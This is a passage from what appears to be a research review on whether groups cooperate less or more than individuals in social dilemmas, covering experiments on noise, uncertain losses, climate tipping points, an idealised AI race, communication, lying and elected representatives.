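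Noise is especially damaging to grim trigger, because the first accident ends cooperation for the rest of the match. If, hypothetically, each side's choice went wrong 5% of the time, two players who both wanted to cooperate would have only a 36% chance of getting through ten rounds without an accident. A forgiving strategy lets the players recover, but it may also excuse an opponent who defected on purpose.

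Players in this experiment chose their strategies from a long list. Groups used forgiving strategies and tit-for-tat more than individuals did, which suggests that discussion helped them allow for accidents. But always defecting was the most popular strategy among both. In a comparison without noise, Cooper and Kagel report that both groups of three and individuals cooperated 80% to 90% of the time. The game's SizeBAD was only 5%, so cooperation was easy for everyone and groups had little room to do better.

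### When players also fight over the proceeds

*Cooperation under the Shadow of Political Inequality* (Rosokha, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) found that groups did worse than individuals. At Purdue University, 288 students played a three-player game in which each player was either one student or a pair who had to agree. The game was modelled on political parties that must work together after competing in an election.

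Each round had two stages. In the first, a player who defected received 60 whatever the others did. If all three had equal power, a player who cooperated received 110 if both others cooperated, 50 if one did and 40 if neither did. This is a stag hunt, and in a single round cooperating earns more on average if each of the others is more than about 46% likely to cooperate. In the second stage, players could spend their earnings on power, which determined how the gains from cooperation would be divided in the next round. After each round there was a seven-in-eight chance of another.

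When those already in power had no advantage, individuals' first-round cooperation rose from 58% in the first match to 87% in the tenth, but their cooperation across all rounds fell from 58% to 48%. Groups started at about the same level as individuals but cooperated about 18 percentage points less from the fifth round on.

The contest for power used up much of the gain from cooperation. After all three had cooperated, groups spent an average of 34 on the contest, leaving 76 of the 110. After all three had defected, they spent about 3 and kept 57. The reward for cooperating was therefore about 19, compared with 50 in the first stage alone. Cooperation among three is also fragile. After full cooperation, groups cooperated again 83% of the time, slightly more often than individuals, but three groups deciding independently at that rate would all cooperate again only 57% of the time.

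After cooperating while both other players defected, groups cooperated again 26% of the time and individuals 40%. The groups at Ohio State were much more patient, giving a stranger two or three chances to catch on.

In another version, current power multiplied the effect of spending, so players who were ahead could spend less to stay ahead. Cooperation fell towards zero within a match for both groups and individuals. Small differences in power grew, and a player entitled to less than about a tenth of the proceeds does better by defecting.

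Rosokha and colleagues suggest that people mind earning less than their rivals more when they are in a group. They base this on computer simulations in which groups cooperated less than individuals only if the simulated players were envious. But groups in the experiment spent less than individuals on the contest, which would be surprising if they were more envious. Groups' cooperation also dropped more steeply after a disappointment, which looks more like distrust than envy.

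### Fitting the results to the psychology experiments

Cooper and Kagel's results seem to contradict the discontinuity effect. Much of the conflict disappears once the two designs are side by side.

| | Standard psychology experiment | Ohio State experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Number of matches | 1 | 6 to 12 for groups |
| Opponents | The same throughout, met face to face each round | A new one each match, never met |
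| Members in a group | 3 | 2 |
| SizeBAD | 11% over ten rounds | 26% |
| Groups compared with individuals | Less cooperative | Less cooperative at first, more later |

The number of matches probably matters most. If Cooper and Kagel had stopped after one match, they too would have reported that groups cooperate less. The psychologists' result may therefore correctly describe how groups behave with their first opponent.

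Groups probably cooperate more over time because they learn, but they do so between matches. In the Ohio State experiment, the rate of mutual cooperation hardly changed after the first few rounds of a match. Groups changed their behaviour when they met a new opponent and could begin again. Within a single match they can't start over, and they are reluctant to change course, so their behaviour stays much the same. This could explain why Takemura and Yuki found no significant trend over ten rounds.

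Another difference is that the two sides talked before every choice in the psychology experiments but could not talk to each other at Ohio State. A friendly conversation normally helps individuals more than groups, so its absence may be why the gap in the first match was only nine percentage points.

Payoffs cannot explain the conflicting results, because the psychologists' groups competed more than individuals in the game with the stronger incentive to cooperate. In that game, at Hokkaido, defecting against a cooperator gained 41 yen, and mutual defection cost each side 41 yen a round. At Ohio State, the gain was 70 and the cost 30. For cooperation to be worthwhile, a player needed to be only 11% confident that the opponent would cooperate at Hokkaido, compared with 26% at Ohio State.

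The payoffs may help explain why the psychologists found more evidence of greed and the economists more of fear. Some of the best evidence for greed comes from games played once, in which a cooperator who is exploited can't retaliate later. When a match is likely to last nine more rounds, anyone who expects retaliation stands to lose more than they gain by exploiting a cooperator, so distrust is the main reason left to defect. Groups could be both greedier and more fearful than individuals and still end up cooperating more, provided they see that cooperation is in their interest.

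### What remains unexplained

The findings on communication between opponents are the hardest to reconcile with the rest. In *Cooperation through communication*, Kagel (2018) let opponents communicate freely in a finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, and first-round cooperation reached 95% to 100% for both groups and individuals, leaving no gap between them. The psychologists, however, found that talking widened the gap. Their 15-second meetings may have been too short, but nobody has shown that this explains the difference.

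It is also unclear whether groups are steadier because they reason better or because two people find it hard to agree on a change, both of which Cooper and Kagel mention as possibilities. One experiment with individuals supports the first explanation, since people who scored higher on cognitive tests were less likely to abandon mutual cooperation. The messages and the groups' failure to escape from mutual defection support the second. A larger group with a majority vote might behave quite differently from two people who each have a veto. In Morgan and Tindale's groups of three, a single member who wanted to compete often prevailed, whereas two partners at Ohio State who disagreed kept doing what they had been doing before.

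Leading by example may work only when groups expect many more rounds. Cooper and Kagel (2022) say in a draft of their paper that long matches probably made it popular, because a failed attempt sacrificed little compared with what success would bring. If the chance of another round were 75% instead of 90%, a group could expect only three more rounds, and success would be worth 90 instead of 270. A single attempt, which gives up 70, would then be worthwhile only if the opponent were at least 78% likely to follow.

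## Experiments with uncertain losses and with an AI race

In most of the games so far, players knew exactly what each combination of choices would earn, but in many real restraint dilemmas, going ahead brings only a chance of harm. In *Group Cooperation under Uncertainty*, Gong, Baron and Kunreuther (2009) made the losses in a prisoner's dilemma uncertain and changed nothing else, and the difference between groups and individuals reversed.

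### A certain loss or a chance of one

At an American university, 202 people, mostly students, played either as individuals against individuals or in groups of three against other groups. Groups decided unanimously or by majority vote. Everyone knew that each match lasted ten rounds, and they played 5 to 12 matches, each against a new opponent. In each round, players could cooperate by investing 45 units in protection or defect by not investing.

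In one version the losses were certain:

| | Opponent invests | Opponent does not |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | Lose 45 | Lose 65 |
| Do not invest | Lose 40 | Lose 52 |

In the other version, players without full protection risked a larger loss:

| | Opponent invests | Opponent does not |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | Lose 45 | Lose 45, plus a 20% chance of losing another 100 |
| Do not invest | 40% chance of losing 100 | 52% chance of losing 100 |

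Each outcome costs the same on average in both versions, so a player who cares only about average earnings should play both versions the same way. Neither version requires much trust. Over ten rounds, the SizeBAD is about 18%, between the values for the month-long experiment and the Ohio State games.

The players invested at these rates:

| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Certain losses | 78% | 32% |
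| Chance of loss | 22% | 52% |

When losses were uncertain, groups became more cooperative than individuals, by 31 percentage points in a regression that controlled for the round, the match and lasting differences between players. This reversal came mostly from individuals, whose cooperation fell by 56 points under uncertainty, while that of groups rose by 20. Gong and colleagues note that earlier experiments had also found individuals less cooperative when chance affected the payoffs. The samples were small, with only 22 individuals and 16 groups in the version with certain losses.

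The result for certain losses is hard to reconcile with Kagel and McGee's ten-round matches, in which groups ended up more cooperative than individuals. But Kagel and McGee's figures cover only first rounds, while the figures for certain losses are averages over all rounds. Their groups were also pairs who had to agree, whereas the groups here had three members, two of whom could outvote the third.

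### Caution and the fear of blame

Recordings of the groups' discussions suggest why they behaved so differently in the two versions. When losses were certain, half of the groups had a member who worked out that defecting always costs less in a single round and could easily persuade the others with the numbers. Thirteen of the 14 recorded groups accepted every proposal to defect for a higher profit. When losses were uncertain, only 17% of groups had a member who worked this out. Eleven of the 30 recorded groups rejected at least one proposal to defect, and most of these refusals were about risk.

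This could explain why groups were no longer less cooperative than individuals, but not why they became more cooperative. Gong and colleagues also suggested that group members might want to avoid guilt and blame if a risky choice went wrong, or might feel pressure to look nice in front of each other.

*Why do groups cooperate more than individuals to reduce risks?* (Gong, Baron and Kunreuther, 2013) tested these ideas in a follow-up experiment. Fifty groups and 32 individuals played the uncertain version against a computer. Players knew the computer's chance of investing, which fell from 60% in the first round to 17% in the last regardless of their choices. Investing therefore could not help another person or encourage future cooperation. Groups still invested 38% of the time, compared with 29% for individuals, so they seem to have been more cautious. But the gap was less than a third as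 large as when people played against other people, so caution is probably only part of the explanation.

The researchers also questioned people before they played human opponents. On a scale from 0 to 100, group members rated the other side's likelihood of investing at 64, while individuals rated it at 54. The difference was borderline statistically significant. Among group members who thought defecting was a good strategy but would not argue for it, 69% mentioned avoiding blame as a reason, 54% mentioned avoiding guilt, and only 4% mentioned being nice.

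Caution can turn the game into a stag hunt. If the opponent invests, paying 45 removes a 40% chance of losing 100. If the opponent does not, the same payment only cuts the chance from 52% to 20%. A moderately cautious player may therefore find investing worthwhile only if the opponent also invests. In that case, a group that is both more cautious and more trusting than an individual has two reasons to invest.

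In the accountability experiment described earlier, group members became more competitive when they had to answer to their own side, but competing didn't expose them to a large loss. Perhaps members avoid whichever choice would be harder to defend afterwards, and competing is harder to defend when it could lead to disaster. Gong and colleagues also mention preliminary results from games about gains rather than losses, in which groups were again more cooperative under uncertainty, but by a smaller margin.

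### A disaster with an unknown trigger point

Players in Gong and colleagues' game knew the odds and could remove all danger if both invested. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, studied what happens when people know that too little effort will cause a disaster but don't know how much is enough. Their threshold is a total amount of effort, whereas the threshold that separated the two games in the LessWrong model was a chance of doom.

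In the experiment, 500 students in Magdeburg played individually in groups of ten, in roles modelled on countries that limit their emissions. Each player could contribute up to ten chips at 10 cents each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip contributed paid 5 cents to each of the ten players. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, each player lost €15. The threshold was either 150 chips or a random number from a range centred on 150. Players made non-binding proposals and pledges, and then chose their contributions once.

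Suppose the others contribute their share of the amount that is certain to be enough. A player who withholds one expensive chip saves 95 cents, because the chip costs €1 and pays back 5 cents. If the threshold is known, withholding that chip brings on the disaster and costs the player €15. If the threshold could lie anywhere in a range w chips wide, withholding it adds only a 1/w chance of disaster. Contributing is in the player's own interest when

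15/w ≥ 0.95,

which means that the range can be at most 15.8 chips wide. Within that limit the game resembles a stag hunt, and beyond it a prisoner's dilemma. The ten players together would gain from contributing in every version. Even with a range of 100, an expensive chip returns 50 cents to them directly and reduces their combined expected loss by €1.50.

| Threshold | Width of range | Sets that averted disaster, out of ten | Players who contributed what they had pledged |
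|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 8 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 10 | 4 with certainty, and 6 with a chance of at least 30% | 80% |
| 140–160 | 20 | None | 55% |
| 135–165 | 30 | None | 46% |
| 100–200 | 100 | None with certainty, and 1 with a 7% chance | 18% |

Success collapsed as the width rose from 10 to 20, as the calculation predicts. When the width exceeded the limit, players still contributed more than pure self-interest would suggest, partly because half the chips were so cheap, but not enough to prevent the collapse.

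Barrett and Dannenberg had already found, in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), that uncertainty about the size of the loss did not have this effect. The results seem to differ because a player's own restraint protected that player much more in Gong and colleagues' game, where investing always cut the investor's risk by 32 or 40 percentage points. In Barrett and Dannenberg's game, when the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, one more chip cut the risk by one percentage point.

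Better information that arrives late may not undo the harm done by uncertainty. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) had 240 people in Australia play a ten-round version in groups of six. Most groups began with a threshold that could be anywhere from $0 to $240. Halfway through, some of these groups learned that it was within 30% of $120, and others learned that it was within 10%. Only the more precise information increased cooperation. It also lowered the probability of disaster, but not reliably.

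### A race between two companies

Unlike the threshold games, the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* has a winner, so players are tempted to get ahead of each other. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and paired them as rival companies in a race for "technological supremacy". Their main analysis covers 338 people.

In every round, each player chose Safe development, which advanced the company by one step, or Unsafe development, which advanced it by one and a half. The choices also paid small sums immediately:

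| | Opponent plays Safe | Opponent plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and each later one. The player with more steps won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each. Players could see each other's past choices, progress and accumulated risk.

Only a winner or a tied player could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything that player had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in a third of the rounds faced a 20% risk. The loser kept the small payments for each round, however often they had chosen Unsafe. A setback never hurt the other player, so the experiment included no shared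 catastrophe.

### The temptation to edge ahead

In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60%, for example, two players who always choose Safe tie, and each gets 50 + 9 × 1 = 59. A player who always chooses Unsafe against a Safe opponent wins 100 + 9 × 2.4 = 121.6 but keeps it only 40% of the time. That averages about 49, so the player would do better by always choosing Safe too.

A single Unsafe move puts the player half a step ahead, which is enough to win the whole prize. Without a setback, the player earns 100 + 2.4 + 8 × 1 = 110.4. The risk of a setback is only 60%/9, or 6.7%, so the average payoff is about 103. The opponent, whose moves have not changed, drops from 59 to 8.6.

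| Player's choices over nine rounds | Opponent always Safe | Opponent always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | 59 | 5 |
| Unsafe once | 103 | 7 |
| Always Unsafe | 49 | 27 |

If players had to choose one policy for the whole race, the top and bottom rows would form a stag hunt. The middle row makes mutual Safe play unstable, because a player whose opponent always plays Safe earns more by playing Unsafe anywhere from one to seven times than by never playing it.

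A player is still tempted to play Unsafe, though less so, when the opponent answers each Unsafe move with one of their own. From the fifth round on, the race has a one-in-five chance of ending before the opponent can answer. That chance of winning 100 instead of 50 raises the player's average payoff by 10, while the added risk of a setback lowers it by about 6. If both players reason this way, they can end up playing Unsafe throughout and averaging 27 each.

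The maximum risk has little effect on the value of edging ahead. Against a Safe opponent, a single Unsafe move earns about 109 when the maximum is 10%, 103 when it is 60% and 99 when it is 90%. The maximum matters more when both players keep escalating. At 90%, two players who always choose Unsafe average only 7 each. If one of them instead plays Safe in one of the nine rounds, that player loses the race by half a step but avoids the setback risk and keeps 16.6, more than the winner can expect.

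When the maximum risk is 10%, there is barely a dilemma, because two Unsafe players average 61 each, slightly more than two Safe players. Fernández Domingos and Han calculate that mutual restraint is better for both players only when the maximum risk is above about 13%.

### What the players did

Players chose Unsafe 56% of the time whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%. Their willingness to take risks, measured in a separate gambling task, did not predict how they raced. Neither result matched the main predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han registered before the experiment, which were that people would play Safe more often at the higher risk and that their general attitude to risk would predict how often they played Unsafe.

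The researchers added the 10% version later, and players in it chose Unsafe 64% of the time. The difference is statistically significant in a simple comparison, but not in regressions that cover the second round onwards and control for the players' backgrounds. The samples were also not closely matched, as South Africans made up 69% of the players in the 10% version and 23% in the 60% version.

After these failures, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the data. In their main analysis, the strongest predictor of a player choosing Unsafe was the opponent choosing it in the previous round, which roughly doubled the odds. In the regression they had planned in advance, which allowed for lasting differences between pairs, the estimate was less than half as large and narrowly missed statistical significance. Some of the apparent retaliation may therefore come from pairs in which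 both players were inclined to play Unsafe anyway.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Among players who had just seen a round of mutual Safe play, those who were further behind were more likely to choose Unsafe. This association was just significant with each player's first move included (p = 0.048), but not without it (p = 0.113). After a player's own Unsafe move, the estimates were reversed, with leaders slightly more likely to play Unsafe again. People who play Unsafe also tend to get ahead, so it is difficult to say how position itself affects later choices.

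Still, falling behind probably has some effect. At a maximum risk of 60%, a player who is half a step behind and stays there gets almost nothing, while one Unsafe move can restore a tie worth more than 50. Fernández Domingos and Han also cite contest experiments in which people took greater risks when they were unlikely to win. Researchers could test the effect properly by assigning some players a deficit at random.

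The researchers also simulated players who imitate more successful strategies. According to a later paper, the main version of this simulation predicted that players would choose Unsafe 99% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, 98% when it was 60% and 2% when it was 90%. Real players were much less sensitive to risk, and the simulation resembled them only when its learning was much noisier. One reason may be that the players raced once, for about nine rounds, and had little chance to learn how different strategies turned out.

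### Language models in the same race

In the later paper, *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), AI language models played the game. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe moves ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe 22% and 33% of the time. GPT-5.4-nano, at 54%, came closest to the human average of 56%.

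Models and people had similar averages but played differently. When Pham and colleagues sorted the races into eleven common patterns, people showed all eleven, while most models showed only a few. Telling a model that its company's executive was very tolerant of risk, rather than very averse to it, raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. People's own attitudes to risk made almost no difference to how they played.

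These choices may not reflect an understanding of the race. In a separate check, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but correctly worked out how a round changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. Pham and colleagues did not report this check for the seven models in the main comparison. They also ran races with three to five players, using two of the models, and Unsafe play did not rise steadily with the number of rivals.

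### Would groups race differently?

Each human player in the race represented a company but decided alone. Neither paper reports a version in which several people run a company together. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest further research on topics such as longer races, monitoring, liability and coordinated slowdowns, but not on group decisions.

Earlier experiments do not give a clear prediction. Groups that fear blame for a large loss might play Safe more often than individuals. But in Gong and colleagues' game, investing was both the cautious and the cooperative choice, whereas in the race the cooperative choice carries a risk of its own. Safe development protects a company from a setback but can make it lose the race by half a step. A member who had argued for Safe would then have to explain why the group lost a prize that one Unsafe move could have saved.

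Groups would also have more opportunity to act on greed. An opponent who keeps playing Safe is the sort of vulnerable opponent that groups in the psychology experiments exploited more than individuals did, and one Unsafe move is enough to take the prize. But groups at Ohio State were less likely than individuals to abandon mutual cooperation once they had established it. If groups did the same in the race, the first few rounds would matter even more for them than for individuals.

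## What communication changes, within groups and between them

One student in the Ohio State experiment thought a single sentence to the other side would have been enough to start cooperation. Experiments in which opponents can talk mostly support that view. Talk within a group has less predictable effects, because the people who stand to lose from the group's decision are not in the conversation.

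### Why anyone should believe a promise

Most of what players tell each other is cheap talk, meaning that it isn't binding and doesn't directly affect payoffs. Promises should therefore not change how players act in a prisoner's dilemma played once, if they care only about the payoffs.

In a stag hunt, a promise to cooperate is worth keeping if the other player believes it, but the other player can't tell from the promise what the speaker intends. In the earlier example of two nuclear-armed states, a state that plans to strike gets −2 if its rival trusts it and refrains, and −4 if the rival also strikes, so even that state has good reason to promise restraint. The rival can believe the promise only because the state would get 0 by keeping it, which is better still.

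A repeated prisoner's dilemma resembles a stag hunt when the players expect enough further rounds, so promises should be more useful in it than in one played only once.

### How much talk helps

In 1995, David Sally reviewed 35 years of experiments on such dilemmas and found that people cooperated significantly more when they could communicate. Balliet (2010), in *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, pooled 45 estimates of the effect and found that communication raised cooperation by an average of 1.01 standard deviations. If cooperativeness follows a bell curve, the average player who can talk is more cooperative than about 84% of players who can't.

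The effect was much larger for face-to-face discussion (1.21) than for written messages (0.46), and larger in dilemmas with more players. It made no significant difference whether people talked only before a repeated game or also during it.

Olivier Bochet and colleagues found in 2006 that chat rooms raised contributions to a common fund almost as much as face-to-face meetings did, whereas exchanging numbers by computer had no effect. Perhaps it matters most that people can say what they like, whether aloud or in writing.

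### Promises, friendliness and agreement

Talking might help because people understand the game better afterwards, like each other more, feel bound by their promises, or expect more of the other side. Kerr and Kaufman-Gilliland found in 1994 that discussion worked largely because it led people to make commitments, which they then honoured, and not because it improved their understanding of the game.

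Friendliness alone doesn't seem to be enough to increase cooperation either. *How communication increases interpersonal cooperation in mixed-motive situations* reports two experiments with individuals. In the first, where players also had a safe third option, talking about the game made them more cooperative, but talking about something else did not. In the second, people cooperated more if they had sent a message about the game, and also if they had received a cooperative one. Talking about the game seemed to increase cooperation by activating norms of fairness and trust.

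*The Effect of Group Decision Making on Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Hopthrow and Hulbert, 2005) examines what happens when players reach an agreement. The researchers put 132 psychology students into groups of six, in which each student privately chose to cooperate or defect. Before choosing, each group discussed the game and made a non-binding decision on whether all six should cooperate, all should defect, or some should do each.

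Cooperation in the first round rose from 38% before the discussion, when the students recorded what they intended to do, to 71% after it. Most of the increase came from sets that had agreed that everyone should cooperate:

| Decision of the six | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| All should cooperate | 35% | 85% |
| Anything else | 43% | 53% |

The students were not assigned to these agreements at random, so something else about the sets could explain part of the difference. But the sets that agreed to cooperate had not been more cooperative beforehand, which makes it more likely that the agreement itself mattered.

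Hopthrow and Hulbert also varied the payoffs. In one version, each student got 209 points if all six cooperated and 200 if all defected, and a lone defector got 220. In the other, the differences from 200 were ten times as large, so the three payoffs became 290, 200 and 400. Eight of ten sets agreed to cooperate in the first version, but only three of eleven in the second.

In the first version, only 31% of the students had wanted to cooperate beforehand. Under majority rule, about 17% of the sets would have agreed to cooperate, but 80% did. It seems that one or two people who favoured cooperation could usually persuade the rest. In the second version, the results fitted majority rule better. This suggests that arguments for cooperation are somewhat less persuasive when there is more to gain by defecting. But the difference between the two versions disappeared after the first round, and with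 only 21 sets and points that bought pens and pencils, this is weak evidence about large stakes.

### Talking once or talking throughout

Balliet found no clear advantage in talking during a repeated game. Dvorak and Fehrler (2024), in *Negotiating Cooperation under Uncertainty*, found an advantage when players cannot see exactly what their opponents have done.

In the experiment described in the 2018 version of their paper, Dvorak and Fehrler had 458 people at the University of Konstanz play seven matches as individuals, each against a new opponent. After every round there was an 80% chance of another. Each choice also had a 10% chance of being switched to its opposite, and the opponent's earnings depended on the result, not the original choice. On average, a player earned 27 for mutual cooperation, 19 for mutual defection, 35 for defecting against a cooperator and 3 for cooperating against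 a defector.

Some players could not talk at all, some could chat by computer before the first round of each match, and others could chat before every round. The researchers also varied what players could see. The last three columns of the table are in percentage points, and the declines are measured from the first round of a match to the eleventh.

| What players saw | SizeBAD | Rise in cooperation from one chat | Fall during match, one chat | Fall during match, chat every round |
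|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices and results | 40% | 53 | 10 | None |
| Results on both sides, but not the opponent's choice | 76% | 39 | 31 | 8 |
| Only the result of the opponent's choice | 77% | 44 | 35 | Less than 1 |

SizeBAD is higher in the last two rows because a player who follows grim trigger and can't see the opponent's choice will eventually punish an accident. Without talk, 28% to 43% of players cooperated in the first round of the last three matches. With a single chat, more than 90% did, even where cooperating required 76% or 77% confidence in the opponent. One chat was enough to start cooperation in all three conditions, but was much less effective at maintaining it when players had to guess what their opponents had done.

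The evidence on how well cooperation lasted is less certain for experienced players. In the last three matches, cooperation in the two conditions with hidden choices still fell by 36 points after a single chat and by only 12 or 13 points with repeated chats, but these differences were not significant at the 5% level.

### What opponents say to each other

The messages help explain the decline. In almost every pair, someone proposed that both cooperate. Fewer than 10% of players threatened punishment, and fewer than 10% proposed a more elaborate plan, so most pairs had not agreed what to do if something went wrong. Two players who always mean to cooperate have only a 35% chance of getting through five rounds without an accidental defection.

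A bad result is also hard to interpret. If players intend to cooperate nine times in ten, it is as likely to be an accident as a defection. When something went wrong, players who could still talk exchanged information about results and payoffs, expressed disappointment and sometimes accused each other of cheating. This was usually enough to keep them cooperating:

| Cooperation in the next round, when players saw only the result of the opponent's choice | No talk | One chat | Chat every round |
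|---|---|---|---|
| After cooperating and seeing a bad result | 43% | 59% | 73% |
| After defecting and seeing a bad result | 4% | 7% | 37% |

In this condition, only the opponent could see how a player's choice had turned out. After a bad result, players told the opponent 31% of the time that they had cooperated, and 75% of these claims were true. When both sides could see the results, such claims were rarer and 84% were true. These claims were therefore some evidence of cooperation, but a player who accepted every one would sometimes have forgiven a deliberate defection.

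Warnings of retaliation seem to add little to the effect of talk between individuals, perhaps because people expect retaliation anyway. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) used a version of the same game without accidents. When two people could chat before every round, half of their messages were one or two words long. About 45% of all messages contained a promise, and none contained a threat. Yet the researchers estimated that 40% of these players followed tit-for-tat and 28% followed grim trigger, both of which punish defection.

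In the same experiment, other people played against an AI chatbot, GPT-5.2. They cooperated in 49% of rounds without talk, 84% after a single chat and 85% when they could chat before every round. Further chats added little, probably because the chatbot almost always began by cooperating and rarely defected first, so there was little lost cooperation to restore. Anwar and Georgalos also report that participants kept their promises but carried out only half of their threats. The result for threats is weak evidence about people, however, because by the paper's own counts they made at most about 14 of the 108 threats and the chatbot made the rest.

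### Talk inside a group that faces an outsider

In Hopthrow and Hulbert's experiment, one or two people could often persuade six to cooperate. In Morgan and Tindale's groups, which faced another group, lone members had that kind of influence mainly when they wanted to compete.

Hopthrow and Hulbert suggest that this is because not everyone in the dilemma takes part in the discussion. When six players agree to cooperate, the agreement covers every choice that affects them. But three group members who agree to cooperate with another group settle only their own side's choice, and anyone who argues for competing can point out that the other side has promised nothing.

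Discussion can also make dishonesty easier. In *I Lie?*, people could earn more by making a false report, first alone and then as members of a group. They lied considerably more in groups, whether or not the other members profited from the lie. The main reason was the discussion. In 51% of the 78 groups, someone explicitly argued for lying, and about 43% of all messages argued for dishonesty, compared with 16% for honesty. The number of members who had lied when alone made no real difference, so the increase wasn't simply due to dishonest people influencing the others. Members seem to have persuaded each other that the rule of honesty didn't really apply.

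In *Do Groups Lie More Than Individuals?*, Cohen, Gunia and colleagues (2009) found that groups lied more than individuals when lying was certain to earn them the most, but relatively less when honesty could be strategically useful. The researchers concluded that groups do whatever best serves their economic interest. If so, groups' honesty depends more on the payoffs than individuals' honesty does, but groups are not generally less honest.

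### Why talk widens the gap

Wildschut and colleagues found that free communication between the two sides widens the gap between groups and individuals, because talking helps individuals more. Insko, Schopler and colleagues (1993), in *The Role of Communication in Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity*, had found the same effect in a game with a safe third option. When the two sides could not talk, individuals chose the safe option more than groups did. Individuals therefore cooperate much less when they can't talk, which narrows the gap between them and groups. Insko and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why other prisoner's dilemma research, in which opponents usually could not talk, had produced different results.

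The reason groups respond less to talk is less clear. The standard experiment gave groups and individuals the same 15 seconds to communicate, so groups did not have less opportunity. Insko and colleagues had predicted the result because they assumed that people expect groups to be hostile and therefore find their messages less credible. The result is consistent with that, but it would look much the same if groups believed the messages and took advantage of them. Groups may also lie. A group that wants to exploit its opponent has good reason to promise cooperation first, and the research on lying suggests that its members would find the lie easy to justify.

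It may also have mattered that only one member of each group met the opponent, while the other two heard about the conversation second-hand. If talking makes individuals feel they owe each other fairness, the other two may not have felt that obligation. This might help explain why Kagel found no gap when opponents could communicate freely. But nobody seems to have tested this by comparing meetings between whole groups with meetings between single members.

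### When cheap talk is enough

Whether people keep their promises depends a great deal on what they gain by keeping them. In Barrett and Dannenberg's climate game, nearly all players honoured their non-binding pledges when withholding a contribution could cause the disaster, but few did when withholding one would make almost no difference.

A single conversation can therefore be enough if each side does best by cooperating when it trusts the other, and each can see what the other does afterwards. In the Konstanz game, two players who follow grim trigger and see each other's choices can expect about 135 each over an average match. A player who promises to cooperate and then always defects can expect 111, which is more than the 95 from mutual defection but less than the player would get by keeping the promise.

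When players can't see each other's choices, they need some way to tell accidents from cheating, such as inspection or continued talk. In the Konstanz experiment, chatting before every round kept cooperation about as steady as seeing the opponent's choices did. This worked among people who mostly told the truth and had little to lose by believing a false excuse. Continued talk is also not open to everyone, since competition law restricts what rival companies may discuss.

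Talk is least reliable when a player gains by breaking a promise even if the other side keeps its own, as in a single prisoner's dilemma or the last round of a repeated one. In those cases, an agreement needs to bind both sides and carry a penalty large enough to remove the temptation to break it. *Communication, commitment, and deception in social dilemmas* describes an experiment in which strangers could make public statements before playing an indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation fell when players could publicly commit to a choice, possibly because a player can safely exploit an opponent who has committed to cooperating.

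Groups probably need penalties for breaking promises more than individuals do. If Cohen and colleagues are right, a group's unenforced promise is less reliable than an individual's when the promiser is sure to gain by breaking it. It may be more reliable in a long relationship where a reputation for honesty is useful.

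## Leaders, representatives and officials as experimental subjects

Most groups in these experiments were students of equal standing who chose together and shared the result. A company or a state more often acts through one person, such as a chief executive, a minister or a negotiator, who answers to others for what happens. That person is usually older and more experienced than a student, and often has advisers. Researchers have mostly studied these differences separately, so their combined effect is largely unknown.

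### Playing with other people's money

Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues (2016), in *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion*, studied representatives, who each choose on behalf of a group that shares the result. The 630 participants, students from five German universities, played a threshold game modelled on climate negotiations. In the basic version, six players start with €40 each and can put €0, €2 or €4 into a shared account in each of ten rounds. If the account reaches €120, a fair share of which is €20 each, all six keep whatever money they have left. If it falls short, they have a 90% chance of losing that money.

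In the version with representatives, 18 students formed six "countries" of three and had a target of €360. One member of each country managed all three members' money while the other two watched. In a third version, 18 students played for themselves towards the same target. Each version had fifteen sets of players, and each set played the game three times.

The computer picked the first representatives at random, so the first game shows how people behave when they play for others instead of themselves. Nine of the fifteen sets of individuals in the six-player version reached the target, compared with five of the fifteen sets of representatives. Chance could easily produce that difference. The amounts contributed are better evidence, because representatives gave significantly less, relative to the target, than the individuals did.

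Milinski and colleagues attribute this to the more competitive mindset that Reinders Folmer and others found in representatives in 2012. But the design can't separate the effect of being responsible for other people's money from the effect of being watched by them. Playing for others also doesn't always reduce cooperation. At Ohio State, students who decided for both themselves and a partner who watched silently cooperated about as much as individuals did.

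### Whom the voters chose

After the first and second games, each country voted on whether to keep its representative. In most sets, the members also wrote non-binding pledges that only their own country could read. Representatives re-elected after the first game had contributed significantly less than those who lost. After the second game this difference was no longer significant, but people who had pledged to give less than their share were significantly over-represented among the winners, a pattern that was not clear in the first election. Winners generally did what they had pledged. Of 42 re-elected representatives who had given less than a fair share, 34 did so again in the next game.

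People seem to have voted for candidates like themselves. This is a simpler explanation than Milinski and colleagues' suggestion that voters wanted someone steadfast who would get the other countries to pay. Voters who had made selfish pledges chose selfish candidates 71% of the time and fair ones 10% of the time. Those who had made fair pledges chose fair candidates 79% of the time and selfish ones 15% of the time. If the two kinds of voter were equally common, selfish candidates would get 43% of the votes and fair ones 45%. But majority voting exaggerates whichever kind is more common. If 60% of people were selfish, for example, they would have a majority in 65% of three-person countries.

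### When others make up the difference

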